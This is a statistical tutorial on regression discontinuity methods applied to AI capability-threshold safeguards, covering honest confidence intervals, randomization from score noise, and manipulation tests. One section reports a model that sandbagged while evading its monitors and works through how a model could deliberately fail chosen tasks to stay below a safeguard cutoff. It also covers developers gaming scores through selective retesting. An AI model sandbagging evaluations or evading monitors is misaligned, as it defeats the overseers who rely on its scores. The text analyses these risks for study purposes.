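The reversal means that the researcher can rule out a zero effect with these 24 models only by assuming that the curves are nearly straight. It is not evidence that the safeguards fail, because the estimate is still −11 and, with $K = 2$, the interval runs from a reduction of 23.5 points to an increase of 1.5.

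Most of the uncertainty comes from chance. If the averages were known exactly, $K = 2$ would give a range of −13 to −9, and every value in it would be a clear benefit. Allowing for curvature changes the conclusion here only because the interval that accounts for chance alone already comes within half a point of zero.

### Choosing the window and the weights

Once the researcher has set $K$, they can also choose the bandwidth by picking the window that would give the shortest honest interval. Dropping the models with 11 tasks raises the standard error from 5.34 to 7.25 and lowers the worst-case bias from $1.83K$ to $1.17K$. With $K = 2$, dropping these models increases the margin from 12.5 to 14.9 points, so the three-score window is better. With $K = 5$, it reduces the margin from 17.9 to 17.8 points, so the narrower window is very slightly better.

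This comparison uses the scores, the standard deviation and $K$, but not the average outcomes, so the researcher can't use it to pick a window that makes the safeguards look effective. In the school-leaving data, Kolesár and Rothe's best window shrank from five years to two as they raised $K$ from 0.004 to 0.04. It stayed at two years when they raised $K$ to 0.2, because a narrower window would have had only one year below the cutoff.

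Imbens and Wager drop the window and use a computer to find the weight on each case, minimizing the sum of the variance and the squared worst-case bias. Their method works with discrete scores, and by this criterion it is never worse than local linear regression with the same $K$. For the 24 models with $K = 2$, the best weights are about −0.55, 0.10 and 1.45 below the cutoff and 0.95, 0.10 and −0.05 above it. These weights put more emphasis on the models with 13 and 14 tasks than the fitted lines do. The standard error rises to 5.48, the worst-case bias falls to 3.19, and the interval becomes −23.3 to 1.3.

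That narrows the interval by only 0.2 points at each end. The weights on each side must add up to one and give the right answer for any straight line, so with three scores on each side, only one number per side is left to choose. The method helps more when a test has many possible scores or when a developer uses several tests, since Imbens and Wager also handle cutoffs on more than one score.

### Replacing the limit on curvature

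Kolesár and Rothe offer a second interval for researchers who can't settle on a value of $K$. It assumes that the fitted line is no further from the true curve at the cutoff than it is at the worst-fitting score on the same side. The researcher estimates the misfit at each score and widens the interval to allow for the largest misfit and the uncertainty in estimating it.

In the example, every estimated misfit is zero, with standard errors of up to 2.4 points. The resulting interval is about −23.5 to 1.5, which happens to match the one for $K = 2$. It isn't reliable here because the misfit method needs many cases at each score. The method also does badly when there are many scores. Lalive studied an Austrian programme that extended unemployment benefits from 30 weeks to 209 for people aged 50 or older, with ages recorded in months. In Kolesár and Rothe's reanalysis, intervals based on $K$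 all showed that the extension lengthened unemployment, even when they raised $K$ from 1 to 32. With straight lines and the full age range, the misfit method gave an interval of −31.8 to 60.7 weeks.

Ishihara, Sawada and Yata (2025) argue in *Optimal estimation for regression discontinuity design with binary outcomes* that a limit on the slope may be easier to judge than a limit on curvature. Their method needs only a limit on how much the average outcome can change per unit of the score. If misuse without safeguards changed by at most 5 points per task, and the averages were known exactly, its average at 14 tasks would be between 21 and 31 per cent, so the safeguards would lower misuse by 3 to 13 points. A safety team might well find this limit easier to defend than a value of $K$. However, the assumption doesn't use the upward trend in the data, and the range for the effect includes zero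 once the limit is 8 points per task or more.

Ishihara and colleagues' confidence intervals for binary outcomes keep their coverage in samples of any size. They tried the method on data from Brazil, where federal transfers to municipalities jump at several population cutoffs and few municipalities are close to any one cutoff. Their intervals for the effect of transfers on corruption were much shorter than conventional ones.

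The misuse rate in the example is a percentage, so it needs a more conservative version of their method, based on an inequality that allows each outcome to be anywhere from 0 to 100. Even for a simple comparison of the twelve models with safeguards and the twelve without, that inequality gives a margin of error of about 55 percentage points, before any allowance for bias. Counting every misuse attempt as a separate 0-or-1 outcome would not solve this, because attempts against the same model are not independent.

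*Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2026) gives another confidence interval for 0-or-1 outcomes, and this interval is valid in small samples. The researcher fixes the bandwidth and the smoothness limits before looking at the outcomes. But one of these limits applies to the density of the score near the cutoff, and a count of solved tasks has no density because it is discrete.

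### Fuzzy designs

The usual confidence interval for a fuzzy RD relies on an approximation that becomes accurate only if, with enough data, we could determine both the jump in misuse and the jump in the share of models with safeguards. When the score has gaps around the cutoff, we can't determine these jumps however much data we have.

Noack and Rothe test each possible effect $\theta$ instead of dividing one jump by the other. They subtract $\theta T_i$ from each model's outcome $Y_i$. If $\theta$ is the true effect, the adjusted outcome $Y_i - \theta T_i$ has no jump at the cutoff. They compute an honest interval for the jump in the adjusted outcome and keep $\theta$ if the interval contains zero. The confidence set consists of every $\theta$ they keep. The researcher needs curvature bounds for misuse, $K_Y$, and for the share of models with safeguards, $K_T$. The bound for the adjusted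 outcome is then $K_Y + |\theta|K_T$, so larger candidate effects get a larger allowance for bias.

In their simulations with the correct bounds, these sets contained the true effect close to 95 per cent of the time or slightly more, even when the score was discrete or the jump in treatment was small. When they replaced the allowance for bias with undersmoothing or robust bias correction, coverage fell short in every setting, by up to about 30 percentage points.

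The confidence set can be unbounded if the data are consistent with no jump in treatment at the cutoff. Suppose there are 24 models, and one in four has safeguards at each score below the cutoff and three in four at each score above it. The estimated jump in the share with safeguards is 0.5, with a standard error of about 0.39, so its interval runs from −0.26 to 1.26 even with no allowance for curvature. Because that interval includes zero, the confidence set for the effect extends without limit in both directions. With so few models, we can learn almost nothing about the size of the effect when the rule is fuzzy.

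### Defending a value of K

Without further assumptions, picking $K$ from the data cannot shorten the intervals and still keep their coverage for every curve that a cautious $K$ would allow. RDHonest compares picking $K$ this way to choosing control variables by looking at the results, which also produces intervals that are too short.

Automatic rules avoid this problem by assuming that the curve bends no more near the cutoff than a polynomial fitted to all the data, but they don't help with the 24 models in the example. RDHonest's default rule fits a fourth-degree polynomial on each side of the cutoff, which requires at least five distinct scores per side, and the example has three. Imbens and Wager suggest fitting a quadratic and multiplying its curvature by a factor such as 2 or 4. The fitted curvature in the example is zero, so this rule gives $K = 0$ whatever the factor.

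The data can sometimes show that $K$ is too small, but here they are too noisy. The estimated change in slope between 11 and 13 tasks is 0, with a standard error of $3\sqrt{6} \approx 7.3$ points, so these averages are consistent with almost any plausible $K$.

The choice of $K$ therefore has to be based on knowledge of the test and of misuse. Kolesár and Rothe use their $K/8$ rule in reverse. If the curve departs by at most $S$ points from a straight line between its values at two scores one unit apart, then $K = 8S$. Since no model solves 13.5 tasks, it is easier to apply the rule over two tasks, where the largest departure is $K/2$. With $K = 2$, the average at 13 tasks without safeguards could be at most 1 point away from the midpoint of the averages at 12 and 14. A safety team can judge whether that limit is realistic.

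The typical slope can also guide the choice of $K$. In the school-leaving data, log earnings rise by about 0.02 per year of age, and Kolesár and Rothe considered values of $K$ from 0.02 to 0.04 reasonable, which is one to two times the slope. Misuse in the example rises by 3 points per task, so by the same reasoning $K$ would be 3 to 6. Even $K = 3$ gives an interval that includes zero, from −25.3 to 3.3.

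The choice of $K$ also depends on how capability turns into misuse. If the success rate follows a logistic curve with a slope of 3 points per task near the observed rates, its second derivative never exceeds about 0.3, and the honest interval would still exclude zero. But suppose an attack takes four steps, and a model completes each step with probability $p$, equal to the share of tasks it solves. The attack then succeeds in $100p^4$ per cent of attempts, which is 24 per cent at 14 tasks. Since $p$ rises by 1/20 with each task, the second derivative of this curve is $3p^2$, or about 1.5 at 14 tasks, which is large enough for the interval to include zero. Many serious attacks consist of several steps that must all succeed, so a value of $K$ below 1 would need a specific justification.

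To help choose $K$, a developer could run the same misuse attempts, with safeguards off, against older models and intermediate versions from training, and measure how quickly the slope changes at scores with plenty of data. The results would be informative about 14 tasks only if the slope changes at a similar rate there, which is doubtful if the fourteenth task tests a skill that attackers need.

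A researcher should choose and justify a range of values for $K$ before seeing any misuse results, then report a confidence interval for each value. Reporting the value of $K$ at which the conclusion changes, here about 0.95, also helps readers who disagree about $K$ judge the result for themselves.

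## Chance in the score as a source of random assignment

Every honest interval for the 24 models has depended on a limit on how the misuse curve behaves between 13 and 14 tasks. Chance in the scores is another possible justification for RD. A model that solved 14 tasks on one run might have solved 13 on another, so chance may have decided which models near the cutoff got the safeguards. Thistlethwaite and Campbell originally presented RD this way, as a substitute for an experiment that randomly assigns the treatment near the cutoff.

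### Local randomization

Local randomization treats the cases in a narrow window of scores around the cutoff as a randomized experiment. Cattaneo and colleagues state two assumptions about this window. The first is that a case's score is unrelated to its potential outcomes and the researcher knows how likely each possible assignment was. The second is that the score has no effect of its own on the outcome.

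Random assignment does not guarantee the second assumption. If an exam has a pass mark of 70 and everyone who passes gets a certificate, students who score 69 may lose heart because they narrowly failed. Their later grades may suffer even if the certificate is worthless and the examiners assigned the marks at random.

Together, the assumptions make both curves flat inside the window. This is stronger than continuity, because a continuous curve can be steep.

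The narrowest window in the example holds the four models with 13 tasks and the four with 14. Their misuse rates average 26 and 18 per cent, a difference of −8 percentage points. The researcher can use a permutation test to judge whether chance alone could produce this difference. If the safeguards had no effect on any of the eight models, each would have had the same misuse rate on either side of the cutoff. The researcher therefore calculates the difference in averages for each of the $\binom{8}{4} = 70$ ways to choose which four models get the safeguards. The p-value is the share of these differences that are at least as large in absolute value as the actual one. The test needs no normal approximation, so it is exact even with eight cases.

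Suppose the four models that score 13 have misuse rates of 19, 24, 28 and 33 per cent, and the four that score 14, which have safeguards, have rates of 11, 16, 20 and 25 per cent. The mean rate is 8 percentage points lower with safeguards. Of the 70 possible assignments, 10 give a difference at least this large in either direction, so the p-value is 10/70, or about 0.14. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03, which requires all four models with safeguards to have lower rates than all four without. With three models at each score, the minimum would be 2/20, or 0.10, so even a perfect safeguard could not produce a significant result at the 5 per cent level. Repeating the test for other constant effects gives a 95 per cent interval of −22 to 6 percentage points.

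The local randomization estimate is −8 instead of −11 mainly because the method does not adjust for the upward trend in misuse. An estimate of −8 is correct only if the curve is flat between 13 and 14 tasks, whereas −11 is correct only if it keeps rising by 3 points per task. Local randomization also averages the effect over all eight models, but this explains little of the difference. If the straight lines are right, the effect is −11 at 14 tasks and −10 at 13, for an average of −10.5.

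The researcher cannot check flatness inside this window, because the window has only one score on each side. The slope below the cutoff is 3 points per task with a standard error of 2.1, so these data are also compatible with a flat curve. The better reason to doubt flatness is that more capable models are probably more useful to attackers. Subtracting an estimated trend first would help, but the answer would then depend on having the right trend, and randomization would no longer justify that answer.

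More models would help, but widening the window to include them increases the bias from the trend. Cattaneo and colleagues recommend at least about ten cases on each side, and a window in which the two groups are similar in characteristics fixed before treatment, which for models could include training compute and release date. Using scores from 12 to 15 gives only eight models on each side, and the trend already shifts the estimate to −5.5.

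Cattaneo and colleagues apply the method to US Senate elections from 1914 to 2010 to estimate how winning a seat affects the Democratic vote in the next election for that seat. Their window has 15 losses and 25 wins, all with margins below 0.77 percentage points. The winners' later vote share was 10.2 points higher, with an interval of 5 to 15.3. Local linear regression gave 7.4 points. Both estimates are clearly positive, but the Senate window is much narrower than the 5-point gap between 13 and 14 tasks.

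### Luck with a known distribution

Most work on local randomization assumes complete randomization near the cutoff, according to the review *The Local Randomization Framework for Regression Discontinuity Designs*. Under this assumption, all 70 assignments in the permutation test were equally likely. In practice they are not, because a more capable model is more likely to reach 14.

Eckles, Ignatiadis, Wager and Wu allow for these unequal odds in *Noise-Induced Randomization in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, which the journal *Biometrika* published in 2025. They separate the score $X_i$ from a latent ability $U_i$, which nobody observes. For a capability evaluation, $U_i$ could be the share of tasks a model would solve over many runs. The cutoff rule still has to settle treatment, and the method adds two assumptions:

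- The researcher knows $p(x \mid u)$, the probability of each score $x$ for a model of ability $u$.
- Among models of equal ability, luck in the score is unrelated to the potential outcomes.

The researcher does not have to assume a limit on curvature or know how ability varies among models. The outcome must lie between known bounds, as a percentage does.

The method weights the cases so that the two sides contain the same mix of abilities. Let $\gamma_+(x)$ be the weight on a treated case with score $x$, and $\gamma_-(x)$ the weight on an untreated one. With a cutoff of 14, a model of ability $u$ receives on average the weights

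$$h_+(u) = \sum_{x \ge 14} \gamma_+(x)\,p(x \mid u) \quad\text{and}\quad h_-(u) = \sum_{x < 14} \gamma_-(x)\,p(x \mid u).$$

If $h_+(u)$ and $h_-(u)$ are equal at every ability $u$, then models of each ability get the same weight on both sides of the threshold, even though no score occurs on both sides. Differences in ability then cancel out of the comparison, leaving a weighted average of the treatment effect.

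Eckles and colleagues applied this to 11,306 people in South Africa diagnosed with HIV in 2011 and 2012. The guidelines called for immediate drug treatment if a patient's count of CD4 immune cells was below 350 per microlitre. These counts are noisy, and the researchers estimated from repeated measurements of 553 other people that the logarithm of the count has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.19. A patient whose true count is 350 would therefore have a measured count between about 290 and 420 two times out of three.

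In their 2020 draft, the noise-based estimate is that eligibility for immediate treatment raised the share of patients still in care a year later by 11.2 percentage points, with an interval of 1 to 21. Local linear regression, with an allowance for curvature, gave 16 points and an interval of 8 to 25. The noise-based interval is wider, but it excludes zero and requires no assumption about how retention varies with the true count.

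The noise also limits curvature, because random error blurs any sharp bend. In the HIV data, this limit was too loose to provide a useful value of $K$, and local linear regression using it gave an interval of −21 to 19 points.

Their educational application uses the real test scores of 18,174 American children but an invented treatment, a programme supposedly given to those who scored above a cutoff in kindergarten. A child's untreated outcome was whether they reached a fixed score in first grade, and the treated outcome was whether they reached it in second grade. Both outcomes were available for every child, so the true effect was known. The method's intervals contained the true effect at the cutoff and at the other scores they tried. A developer could use the same approach to estimate what would happen if it lowered the cutoff from 14 to 12.

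### Luck on a 20-task test

If a model solves each task independently with the same probability, its score follows a binomial distribution. The middle column of the table gives the probability of reaching the cutoff on one run of the 20 tasks.

| True success rate | Reaches 14, one run | Average reaches 14, ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.002 |
| 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.53 |

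On a single run, a model with a true rate of 0.60 has a one-in-four chance of getting the safeguards, and a model with a rate of 0.70 has about a two-in-five chance of missing them. The safety rule therefore depends heavily on chance, which the method needs. Among runs that score exactly 13 or 14, the three kinds of model score 14 in 43, 48 and 54 per cent of cases. This is close to an even chance, though the more capable models are more likely to score 14.

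Suppose the three kinds are equally common and there are no others. Models that score 13 then have an average true rate of 0.650, and models that score 14 average 0.657, a difference of only 0.14 of a task. Even with so small a difference, the simple estimate of −8 would be too small. The same luck affects the scores of 11, 12 and 13, yet average misuse still rises by 3 points per task across them. In this population, that would mean about 21 points of misuse for each task of true ability, so 0.14 of a task would be worth 3 points.

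The weights can be worked out exactly for this simple population. To reproduce the mix of abilities among models with 14 tasks, the untreated averages at 11, 12 and 13 tasks need weights of about 1.05, −3.05 and 3.00:

$$1.05(20) - 3.05(23) + 3.00(26) \approx 28.9.$$

The estimated effect is $18 - 28.9 = -10.9$. It is close to −11 largely because the three averages lie on a straight line. But its standard error is 13.6 points, compared with 5.34 for the fitted lines. The large weights of opposite sign that remove the difference in ability also magnify the chance variation in misuse.

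Real models can have any true rate between 0 and 1. No weights on scores from 0 to 13 can match weights on scores from 14 to 20 at every true rate, so binomial noise in the scores only partially identifies the effect. Eckles and colleagues accept some imbalance and choose weights that keep the variance and the worst-case bias low. They then widen the confidence interval to cover the remaining bias.

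In their simulations with binomial scores and 1,000 cases, the method did best on short tests. With 50 questions, its intervals had an average length of 0.27 on an outcome scored 0 or 1, compared with 0.43 for Imbens and Wager's method with an estimated curvature bound. With 200 questions, the lengths were 0.36 and 0.37. None of the simulations was as small as the example. To limit the bias, the method allows for every distribution of ability that fits the observed scores, within a margin that depends on the sample size. With 24 models, that margin is 28 percentage points in either direction on the share of models at or below any score, so very different populations would fit.

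### When the assumed luck is wrong

The binomial model assumes that all tasks are equally hard for a given model, which is rarely true. Suppose a model always solves ten of the tasks, never solves four, and solves each of the other six half the time. It averages 13 tasks, the same as a model that solves each task with probability 0.65. But its score has a standard deviation of 1.2 tasks instead of 2.1, and it reaches 14 with probability 0.34 instead of 0.42.

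That error is dangerous because it overstates the noise. Eckles and colleagues prove that a researcher who assumes too little noise still gets valid intervals, though wider ones. The proof does not cover assuming too much noise, which leads the method to treat models as interchangeable when chance could not have swapped their scores. Eckles and colleagues do not expect the method to work if the assumed noise distribution is badly wrong.

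Tasks can also succeed or fail together, for instance if a broken tool causes five to fail in one run. This adds chance variation to the score, which may not be a problem. If each run in effect has its own randomly drawn success rate, and tasks succeed independently at that rate, the binomial model still works with the run's rate as the latent ability. The method makes no assumption about how these rates are distributed.

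Both problems can affect the same test, so researchers should measure the noise instead of assuming it is binomial. As with the repeated CD4 counts, an evaluator could run the whole test twice on each model under identical conditions. Half the average squared difference between the two scores estimates the variance due to chance.

A careful evaluator will run each task more than twice. This makes the safeguard trigger more reliable, but it weakens the natural experiment by reducing the randomness that the method uses. The last column of the table gives the results when the developer compares the average of ten independent runs with the cutoff. A model with a true rate of 0.65 gets the safeguards 8 per cent of the time instead of 42 per cent, and a model with a rate of 0.60 almost never gets them.

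Prompting and tools cause a different kind of error, which repeated runs do not average out. If a developer's prompts draw out less than a model can do, every run scores too low. The method can still be valid if the researcher defines latent ability as the success rate with those prompts and tools. But the researcher would be wrong to treat differences between prompts as chance, because a team that writes better prompts may also train safer models. Score differences caused by prompting could then be related to misuse for other reasons, and estimating noise from runs with different prompts would overstate how much of the variation in scores is random.

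The method also fails if staff act on what they know about a model's ability beyond its score. Suppose they recognise the models with a true rate of 0.70 and apply safeguards to them even at a score of 13 tasks. The models left without safeguards at 13 then have an average true rate of 0.626, compared with 0.657 for the models at 14. The gap in ability grows from 0.14 of a task to 0.6 of a task, and weights based on the test's noise cannot correct it. Deliberate retesting also breaks the link between luck and treatment.

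### Errors in the researcher's copy of the score

Noise helps only if it is in the score the developer acted on. Dong and Kolesár distinguish this case from the one they study, in which the decision used one score and the researcher has an inaccurate copy of it.

The developer might follow the cutoff perfectly but keep its scores private, and a researcher might then rerun the 20 tasks on every model. With the same three equally common kinds of model, safeguards would protect 40 per cent of the models scoring 12 on the rerun, 42 per cent of those scoring 13 and 45 per cent of those scoring 14. The share would rise by about 2.5 percentage points at each step, with no jump at the cutoff. *The Devil is in the Tails* (2016) makes the general point that error in the observed score can remove the jump in treatment even when everyone obeyed the rule.

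Mori (2017) explains in *Estimating the Variance of Measurement Errors in Running Variables* that a fuzzy design requires the probability of treatment to jump at the cutoff, and that measurement error smooths this jump away. The mixture of treated and untreated models at each score therefore doesn't make the design fuzzy, and a researcher who applied the fuzzy formula would divide by a number close to zero.

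If the copy is always close to the original, the researcher can drop the cases it could misclassify, as with rounded scores. Suppose the copy is always within one task of the developer's score. A model recorded at 12 is then certainly below the cutoff and one recorded at 15 is certainly at or above it, so the researcher drops the models recorded at 13 and 14 and has to extend the lines further. With $K = 2$ and the remaining averages unchanged, the possible effects at a recorded score of 14 run from −19 to −3 points, even before allowing for chance, compared with −13 to −9 with the correct scores.

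A full rerun has no such limit on its error, since an unlucky run can be off by five tasks or more. Mori proposes two estimators of the error's variance, but both require the researcher to assume a family of distributions for the true score and the error. If the developer published the score it acted on and one independent rerun under the same conditions, outside researchers would have the running variable and a measure of its noise.

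## Manipulation of scores by developers and models

Researchers can use chance variation in scores to compare models on either side of the cutoff because nobody controls it. Manipulation, meaning influence over which side a model falls on, can ruin this comparison. Suppose four models would solve 14 tasks, but their developer arranges for two of them to score 13, just below the cutoff. Customers use these two for security work that the safeguards would disrupt, and the abilities that suit them to this work also make them unusually useful to attackers. Without safeguards, 35 per cent of attempts to misuse these two succeed, compared with an average of 29 per cent across all four.

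Six models are now at 13 tasks, and their average misuse rate is 29 per cent instead of 26. The two models left at 14 are the less dangerous ones, so their average with safeguards is 12 per cent instead of 18. Lines fitted to all 24 models give an effect of −19.5 points, although the true effect is still −11. If the safeguards had no effect, the same calculation would still show a reduction of 8.5 points. Collecting more models wouldn't remove this bias if developers moved the same share of them.

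### Precise and imprecise control

Influence over the score does much less damage if it is imprecise. McCrary (2007), in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, calls manipulation complete if someone fully determines the score, and partial if the score also has a random element. For example, an American law on equal employment covers firms with 15 or more workers, and an owner who wants to avoid it can stop hiring at 14. In a secret ballot on whether to unionise, by contrast, the firm and the union can both campaign, but neither can choose the exact tally.

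Partial manipulation usually leaves RD valid because each kind of case is still about as likely to land just above the cutoff as just below it. Suppose a developer lowers a model's true success rate from 0.70 to 0.65 by putting little work into its prompts. The model's chance of reaching the cutoff of 14 on one run falls from 0.61 to 0.42. But among runs that score 13 or 14, the share scoring 14 falls only from 54 to 48 per cent. Weak prompting makes the score a worse measure of capability, but it does little to sort models around the cutoff.

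### Reasons to land on either side

Costly safeguards give a developer a reason to stay below the threshold. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund report that Anthropic gave this as one reason for revising its policy in February 2026. Reaching a higher threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that it had reached one. The old policy also had an escape clause that let Anthropic relax its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones. Williams and Freund argue that relying on this clause would have also given Anthropic an incentive to claim that a release added little risk even when it added a lot.

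A developer can also make crossing a threshold less burdensome. Anthropic considered defining its higher safety levels to be easy to comply with, but decided that this would undermine the intent of the policy. Turning the most burdensome commitments into recommendations, as the revision did, weakens the incentive to keep scores below the threshold. It also makes the treatment under study smaller, because crossing the threshold then triggers fewer binding commitments.

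Caution and concern for reputation favour reporting that a model has crossed a threshold. A company that declared a model safe shortly before an attack would look far worse than one that had protected the model unnecessarily. Anthropic also hoped to use evidence that a model had crossed a threshold to persuade governments and other companies to act, but found that uncertain results made a weak case. A company that wants regulation therefore has some reason to report a clear crossing.

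A developer's caution is easier to handle statistically if it doesn't affect the score. If the developer records a 13 and applies the safeguards anyway, a researcher can see the exception and may be able to use a fuzzy design. If the developer keeps testing until the model reaches the threshold of 14, the researcher can't see the exception in the published score.

### How a developer can move a score

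Someone can move a score without falsifying anything. In Italy, mayors' salaries rise when a town's population passes certain cutoffs, and mayors supervise the local census. In *Regression Discontinuity Designs Based on Population Thresholds*, Eggers, Freier and colleagues (2017) found about 90 cases of a town clearing the 1,000 or 3,000 cutoff by fewer than 10 residents, but only about 20 of a town falling short by fewer than 10. They found no such jump at population figures where no policy changed.

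Some of these officials may have committed fraud, but Eggers and colleagues also describe "selective precision", in which officials carry out legitimate checks only when the checks might help them. For example, a mayor would have reason to request a recount if the town had 999 residents, just below a threshold of 1,000, but not if it had 1,001.

Selective retesting of an AI model works the same way. A model with a true success rate of 0.70 has a 0.61 probability of reaching 14 tasks on one run. If the developer runs the test twice and keeps the lower score, the model gets the safeguards only if both runs reach 14, and the probability of that is $0.61^2 \approx 0.37$. If the developer keeps the higher score, the probability is $1 - 0.39^2 \approx 0.85$. With three runs, the first probability falls below 0.25 and the second rises to 0.94. A developer that can rerun the test without limit will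 eventually get whichever result it wants, so it has precise control over the result without falsifying any run.

Retesting is harmless if the same rule applies to every model, because the lower of two scores can be the running variable. It does harm when the developer chooses which models to retest. Publishing every run would largely solve this problem, because researchers could use each model's first score. For example, suppose the developer retests some of the models that reach 14 and keeps the lower score. A retested model with a true rate of 0.70 then keeps its safeguards with probability 0.61, while a model that first scored 13 never gets them. The share of models with safeguards still jumps at a first score of 14, so a fuzzy design would work.

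Other choices are harder to detect. Some of Anthropic's early evaluations lacked elicitation techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting and best-of-N sampling, which takes the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged the risk of substantially underestimating its models to be low. It also finished one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline to improve elicitation, then extended the interval between evaluations to six months.

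These lapses show how much discretion a developer has over the effort and timing of its tests. If a developer's models gained one task every two months, a model that scored 13 could have a successor capable of 16 by the end of a six-month interval. The lapses are not evidence of manipulation, though, and the delay probably made the scores more accurate.

A developer can influence the score in a similar way by choosing between versions of the test. If two versions are equally hard, using both gives it two scores to pick from, as running one version twice would. If one version is clearly harder, the developer can choose the outcome more reliably. The developer can also move the cutoff. Raising it from 14 to 15 after four models have scored 14 has the same effect on their safeguards as lowering each score by one. If the developer dates its revisions, as Anthropic does, a researcher can at least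 see that the cutoff moved after the scores came in and exclude those models.

### Models that underperform on purpose

Models can also deliberately underperform on evaluations, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model sandbagged without the monitors detecting it. Anthropic reports that its monitoring found no sandbagging in the period covered by the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1. This is mildly reassuring, but OpenAI's result shows that a monitor can miss sandbagging.

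A sandbagging model's score understates its ability. A model that knows the cutoff could control its score more precisely than its developer could, because it could fail selected tasks and finish on exactly 13. Suppose one of the four models that score 13 can solve 17 tasks and uses its full ability when it helps attackers. If the lower line of the example continued to 17 tasks, 38 per cent of misuse attempts against this model would succeed, compared with an average of 26 per cent at 13 tasks. The average at 13 would then rise to 29 per cent and the estimated effect would change from −11 to −15 percentage points, so one model out of 24 would make the safeguards look more effective.

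The bias could be larger if the outcome were the model's own conduct instead of misuse by others. The models just below the cutoff, which have no safeguards, would then include those most prone to deceive their evaluators, and their bad behaviour would make the safeguards look more effective than they are.

Underperformance unrelated to the cutoff does less harm to RD. If every model scored about two tasks below its true ability, the comparison at the cutoff of 14 would still be valid. The developer would have a bigger problem, because its safeguards would start only at a true ability of about 16 tasks.

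### Counting the models on each side

The usual check for manipulation is to look for too many cases on one side of the cutoff and too few on the other. McCrary's density test estimates how common scores are just above the cutoff, $f_+$, and just below it, $f_-$, and checks whether

$$\theta = \ln f_+ - \ln f_-$$

differs from zero. In elections to the US House of Representatives, he found no jump at 50 per cent of the vote. In votes on bills within the House, where members can trade promises and see how their colleagues voted, he found strong evidence of one. Eggers and colleagues estimated $\theta$ at about 1.33 for Italian towns, which means that populations just above a cutoff were nearly four times as common as those just below.

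The standard test for manipulation needs adjusting when scores are whole numbers. Eggers and colleagues found that it tends to put more cases in the first bin above the cutoff than in the first bin below, because all cases exactly at the cutoff go into the upper bin. The test can therefore show a jump in the number of cases at the cutoff when there isn't one.

Frandsen (2017) proposed a test designed for discrete scores in *Party Bias in Union Representation Elections*. The test assumes that the probabilities of neighbouring scores form a fairly smooth pattern, which determines how many cases to expect at the cutoff. Frandsen applied it to American union elections and found signs of manipulation in close votes. The manipulation appeared to favour employers when Republicans controlled the National Labor Relations Board and to favour unions otherwise.

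Frandsen's software, *rddisttest*, requires a limit on how sharply the pattern of probabilities can bend. With the default limit of zero, the probabilities of 13, 14 and 15 lie on a straight line, so about a third of the models with these scores should have a 14. In the original data, 4 out of 12 do. After the developer moves two models down to 13, only 2 out of 12 have a 14, but a number that low would occur by chance 18 per cent of the time. The test would therefore miss the manipulation that changed the estimate from −11 to −19.5. If the developer moved three models, the probability would be 5.4 per cent, and if it moved all four, the probability would be 0.8 per cent.

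An even simpler check is the exact binomial test that Cattaneo and Titiunik describe, which works with discrete scores and needs no large-sample approximation. In the example, eight models score 13 or 14. If each side is equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 7 to 1 has a two-sided p-value of

$$\frac{2(1 + 8)}{2^8} = \frac{18}{256} \approx 0.07.$$

At the 5 per cent level, only an 8 to 0 split counts as evidence of manipulation. If manipulation were common enough to give each of the eight models an 80 per cent chance of landing below the cutoff, the test would detect it only 17 per cent of the time.

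A result that shows no sign of manipulation means just as little. If the eight models split evenly, the 95 per cent interval for the chance of landing above the cutoff runs from 16 to 84 per cent, so one side could be about five times as likely as the other. Larger samples can have this problem too. Fitzgerald (2024) ran 45 manipulation tests on data from 36 RD publications, and in more than 44 per cent of the tests he could not rule out that scores were 50 per cent more common just above the cutoff than just below it. McCrary tried out his test on simulated samples of 1,000 to 50,000 cases, compared with the eight models here.

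Counting scores on each side of the threshold also fails to detect manipulation that goes both ways. McCrary imagines teachers marking an exam that decides which pupils attend summer school. They lower the marks of pupils who would benefit from it and raise the marks of an equal number whom it would harm. The counts on each side don't change, but summer school appears to help even if its average effect is zero. Something similar could happen if one developer lowered a model's score to avoid expensive safeguards while another raised a model's score out of caution.

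A jump in the counts doesn't always invalidate the comparison. If teachers gave bonus points to randomly chosen pupils who had narrowly failed, more pupils would pass, but those on either side would still be comparable. *Manipulation-Robust Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2020) shows that a smooth density, with no jump, guarantees a valid comparison only under extra conditions, such as manipulation going in only one direction. Developers have motives to push scores in both directions, so that condition would be hard to defend here.

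Cerqueti and Ventura (2026), in *Manipulation testing based on Benford's Law for discrete scores*, also argue that comparing counts is not enough, and they compare how scores are spread on each side of the cutoff. Their method divides each side into nine intervals, so it can't work with only three scores per side.

### Comparing characteristics and dropping scores

Comparing models on either side of the cutoff by characteristics fixed before the test, such as training compute, can reveal manipulation as well as help to choose a window for local randomization. Compute usually rises steadily with capability, so only a jump at the cutoff is a warning sign. Cattaneo and Titiunik also recommend checking outcomes that the treatment should not affect. In the Head Start study, these were deaths from causes that the programme could not have prevented. For biological safeguards, one such outcome could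 be the success of misuse attempts in an unrelated domain, provided that the cutoff triggers no safeguards there.

With four models on each side, such checks would miss all but the largest differences. A stricter test assumes that the two groups differ unless the data show they are alike, but eight models would rarely provide enough evidence. Records of the testing might be more informative. If a developer had spent ten times as many hours on prompts for the models that scored 14 as for those that scored 13, a researcher would have good reason to suspect manipulation even without a significance test.

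The last check is to drop the scores nearest the cutoff, where manipulation is most likely, and see whether the estimate changes. Researchers call this a donut-hole analysis. Without the models at 13 and 14, the remaining averages are 20 and 23 per cent below the cutoff, and 20 and 22 per cent above it. Extending the two lines to 14 tasks gives

$$(2 \times 20 - 22) - (3 \times 23 - 2 \times 20) = 18 - 29 = -11.$$

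This removes all the error caused by the two models the developer moved, because both had scores that the researcher dropped. Dropping those scores would not help if under-elicited models had scored 11 or 12.

Dropping scores makes the estimate much less certain when there are so few support points. Each line is now fitted to only two averages and has to extend further, so the standard error rises from 5.34 to 12.7 points. With $K = 2$, the worst-case bias rises from 3.67 to 8 points. The honest 95 per cent interval was −23.5 to 1.5 with all the scores and no manipulation, and is now −40.2 to 18.2.

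## What cutoff studies of other safety triggers found

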